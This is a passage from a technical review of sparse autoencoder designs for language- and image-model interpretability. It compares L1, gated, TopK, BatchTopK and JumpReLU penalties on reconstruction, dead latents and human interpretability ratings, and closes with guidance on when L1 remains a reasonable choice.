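$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, z_i \|d_i\|_2\big),$$

on data scaled to an average length of √*n*. Anthropic mentions values of λ "around 10" in one place and a reasonable default of 20 in another. Treating the penalty as a count, these correspond to thresholds of about 3.2 and 4.5, compared with 2.5 for its older L1 coefficient of 5. The coefficient warms up over the entire run.

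The recipe also penalizes latents that don't fire, with a coefficient of 0.000003. This gives those latents a gradient, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents. The window ε is 2, which for a model with 3,584 dimensions is about 33 times as wide as the window in *Jumping Ahead* once both are on the same scale. Anthropic also lets the approximate gradient reach all the weights, while *Jumping Ahead* used it only for the thresholds. Copying a coefficient from one JumpReLU recipe into another is therefore as risky as copying an L1 coefficient between conventions.

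### Comparisons at the same L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated autoencoders with L1 autoencoders that had 50% more latents, because each L1 training step takes less compute. The gated autoencoders still recovered more of the loss at a given L0 at every tested site in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, they needed half as many active latents to recover the same amount of loss.

In a similar comparison with 32,768 latents, TopK beat the L1 design and performed about as well as gating. Its advantage over L1 grew with the number of latents, and was larger when measured by the effect on the language model's predictions than by squared error.

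The JumpReLU study compares gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but doesn't include an ordinary L1 autoencoder. Each one it tests has about 131,000 latents and was trained on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU always reconstructed activations more faithfully than the gated design and at least as faithfully as TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the other two.

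Numbers for L1 are available from Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, who evaluated the autoencoders released with SAEBench. These are the groups in which all three designs have a similar L0:

| Model and latents | Design | L0 | Squared error relative to L1 | Increase in prediction loss | Loss recovered | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 4,096 | L1 | 79 | 100% | 0.526 | 92.9% | 75.9% |
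| | JumpReLU | 75 | 65% | 0.221 | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| | TopK | 80 | 63% | 0.222 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Pythia-160M, 16,384 | L1 | 164 | 100% | 0.258 | 96.5% | 74.4% |
| | JumpReLU | 150 | 59% | 0.107 | 98.6% | 41.5% |
| | TopK | 160 | 52% | 0.093 | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4,096 | L1 | 85 | 100% | 0.469 | 95.1% | 78.6% |
| | JumpReLU | 84 | 79% | 0.188 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| | TopK | 80 | 81% | 0.219 | 97.7% | 99.9% |

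The L1 autoencoders raise the prediction loss more than twice as much as the others do. On Gemma-2-2B, an L1 autoencoder with 293 active latents recovered 97.9% of the loss, slightly less than a JumpReLU autoencoder with 84 active latents.

Part of this gap comes from the weak activations that inflate L0 in L1 codes, and Rajamanoharan's team acknowledges that pruning them might narrow it. Weak activations can't explain the whole gap, though, since correcting the activation strengths of an L1 autoencoder closed only a small part of the gap between it and a gated one.

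In the wider Pythia autoencoders in the table, L1 kept more latents alive than JumpReLU did, 74% compared with 42%. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments, which had no ordinary L1 autoencoders, JumpReLU and TopK usually had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents are often hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the total, or up to 78 of 131,000, but each adds more than 0.1 to L0, so together they could account for about eight active latents per token.

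### What human raters found

Better reconstruction at the same L0 would not be worthwhile if the latents were harder to understand. Two blinded studies tested for this, and neither found that they were.

Of the two studies, only the gated one includes L1. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, judging whether each was interpretable with "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher than L1 latents on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. This is weak evidence that gated latents are more interpretable and fairly good evidence that they aren't much worse. However, the raters concentrated on each latent's strongest activations, and the designs probably differ most in the weak ones.

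In the JumpReLU study, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders whose L0 values were near 20, 75 and 150. They saw examples from the full range of activation strengths. The 405 ratings were distributed similarly for gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. With 135 ratings per design, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers could be due to chance.

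Automated tests suggest that TopK has fewer spurious weak activations than L1. Gao's team built simple explanations for latents in GPT-2 Small from short token sequences with wildcards. At the same width and a similar L0, the explanations for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents and at least 90% of the precision. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* has no human ratings, but infers from BatchTopK's similarity to TopK that its latents should be about as interpretable.

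### Where L1 holds up

Synthetic data let researchers check the latents against the true features. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and two other types of autoencoder at the same L0 values.

A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained so that its early latents can reconstruct the input without the rest, which encourages them to represent general features. SynthSAEBench trained one to reconstruct the input from the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Matching Pursuit replaces the encoder with a search that adds latents one at a time.

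Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, both in direction and in when they fired, but their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstructions but poor latents. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved and its latents got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between features. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly identical on most measures. The previous comparisons mostly measure reconstruction quality, so they may not show which method learns the best latents.

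With a warm-up, L1 needed no extra loss to revive dead latents, whereas some BatchTopK latents almost never fired at an L0 of 15 despite such a loss. L1 also matched the true directions best when feature strengths varied widely, in a test that raised their standard deviation from 0.5 to as much as 10 while holding L0 at 25. The researchers don't know why. This second advantage is limited to directions, since every design got worse at detecting when features were present.

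L1 scored poorly on reconstruction, directions and detection when features formed deep hierarchies, with up to six levels below each general feature. Features in language probably both vary widely in strength and form deep hierarchies, so the synthetic results don't show which design finds better directions in a language model.

### Combining penalties with newer designs

Two papers from 2026 combined sparsity penalties with activation functions other than the plain ReLU. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added penalties to TopK autoencoders for image models. Their first one is an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK did not select:

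$$R_1 = \sum_{i \in A,\; i \notin S} a_i .$$

Here *a* is the code before selection, *S* is the set of *k* latents selected for this input, and *A* is the set selected for at least one input in the batch. The penalty doesn't directly shrink the selected strengths. It excludes latents outside *A* because they get no signal from the reconstruction error, and the penalty would push them towards becoming dead.

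The second penalty divides the L1 norm by the square root of the sum of squares, taken over all latents in *A*:

$$R_2 = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in A} a_i^2}} .$$

One alternative to the L1 penalty is to penalize the ratio of the code's L1 norm to its L2 norm. The codes (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm, but their ratios are 1 and 2. Squaring the ratio gives the effective number of active latents, which is 1 for the first code and 4 for the second. Halving every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty has no general tendency to shrink the code.

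Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on three image models and two datasets. They chose the λ that most increased interpretability on validation data without hurting reconstruction. Their main score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For CLIP on ImageNet with *k* = 64, the first penalty raised this score from 0.464 to 0.505, while explained variance stayed at 0.824. The largest gains were on a supervised image classifier, where the score rose from 0.189 to 0.290 in one setting.

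The first penalty improved the score in every setting. The second usually gave smaller gains and tended to leave more latents dead, but it made the copies less sensitive to using a different *k* after training. Neither has been tested on a language model. Both also bring back a coefficient to tune, on top of *k*.

Yin and colleagues took trained autoencoders and replaced the activation function, such as ReLU, with a flexible curve that has 20 parameters shared by all latents. They then fine-tuned the whole autoencoder with a penalty that held L0 at its original value. For an L1 autoencoder on Pythia-160M with an L0 of 122, this reduced the squared error by 35%. The learned curve had a smooth jump near zero, similar to the one built into JumpReLU.

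Most of the improvement required changing both the penalty and the activation function. When Yin and colleagues kept the ReLU fixed and fine-tuned everything else in the same way, the error fell by only 2%. When they used the flexible activation function with an L1 penalty, the result "only retraces the teacher's Pareto front", whatever the coefficient. Each autoencoder landed on the same curve of error against L0 that ordinary L1 training had already reached.

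The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so it may be worth trying on an existing L1 autoencoder, but the benefit varies. On a GPT-2 Small autoencoder, the squared error fell by only 3%, while the damage to the model's predictions fell by 29%. Accuracy on a set of classification tasks didn't change, and the study didn't test whether individual latents became easier to interpret.

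### Every design still needs a sparsity level

None of these methods finds the right number of active latents. They differ in how directly the user can set it:

| Design | Sparsity setting | How to set it | Other settings to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ | Sweep or controller | Warm-up, column lengths |
| Gated | λ on the gate | Sweep | Column lengths |
| TopK | *k* | Directly | Loss for reviving dead latents |
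| BatchTopK | Average *k* | Directly | The same loss, and the cutoff used after training |
| JumpReLU with a count penalty | λ or a target L0 | Sweep, controller or directly | ε and the initial thresholds |
| JumpReLU with a tanh penalty | λ | Sweep | *c*, ε and the penalty on silent latents |
| Square root or annealed penalty | λ | Sweep | Column lengths, and the schedule for *p* |
| TopK with an added penalty | *k* and λ | *k* directly, λ on validation data | Which latents the penalty covers |

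Setting L0 exactly makes it easier to compare several sparsity levels, but a badly chosen *k* mixes features just as a badly chosen λ can. Switching from L1 to BatchTopK removes the search for the coefficient that gives an L0 of 50, but finding out whether 50 is a good target takes just as much work.

### When L1 is still a reasonable choice

For a new autoencoder with no special requirements, BatchTopK is the simplest alternative to L1. JumpReLU is about as good if the user is willing to check its extra settings. Both are clearly better than L1 when reconstructions must be accurate with few active latents, or when the analysis compares activation strengths across latents.

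L1 makes sense when a new autoencoder has to be comparable with older ones trained with L1. For example, a study of how latents change between layers or model versions should use the same training method throughout. L1 is also a useful baseline for a new design, provided its coefficient is tuned as carefully as the new design's settings.

L1 is also a reasonable choice when the work depends more on the latents' directions than on their activation strengths, such as steering by a fixed amount. L1 did well on directions in one synthetic test, and its most important latents were unusually reproducible between training runs. It is safer to use a fairly small λ, prune weak activations after training, and fit a scale and shift if the strengths matter later.

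Some methods for tracing a model's computation also work better when latent activations rise continuously from zero, as they do in an L1 autoencoder. Integrated gradients, for instance, estimates a latent's influence by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs. Those gradients can miss the effect of a latent that switches on abruptly, a problem that Rajamanoharan's team raises for its own gated design.

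Finally, L1 suits small autoencoders when simple code is a priority. It needs no sorting or approximate gradients, and at small widths a warm-up can replace a loss that revives dead latents. In much wider autoencoders, such as Anthropic's largest, many latents can die despite the warm-up.
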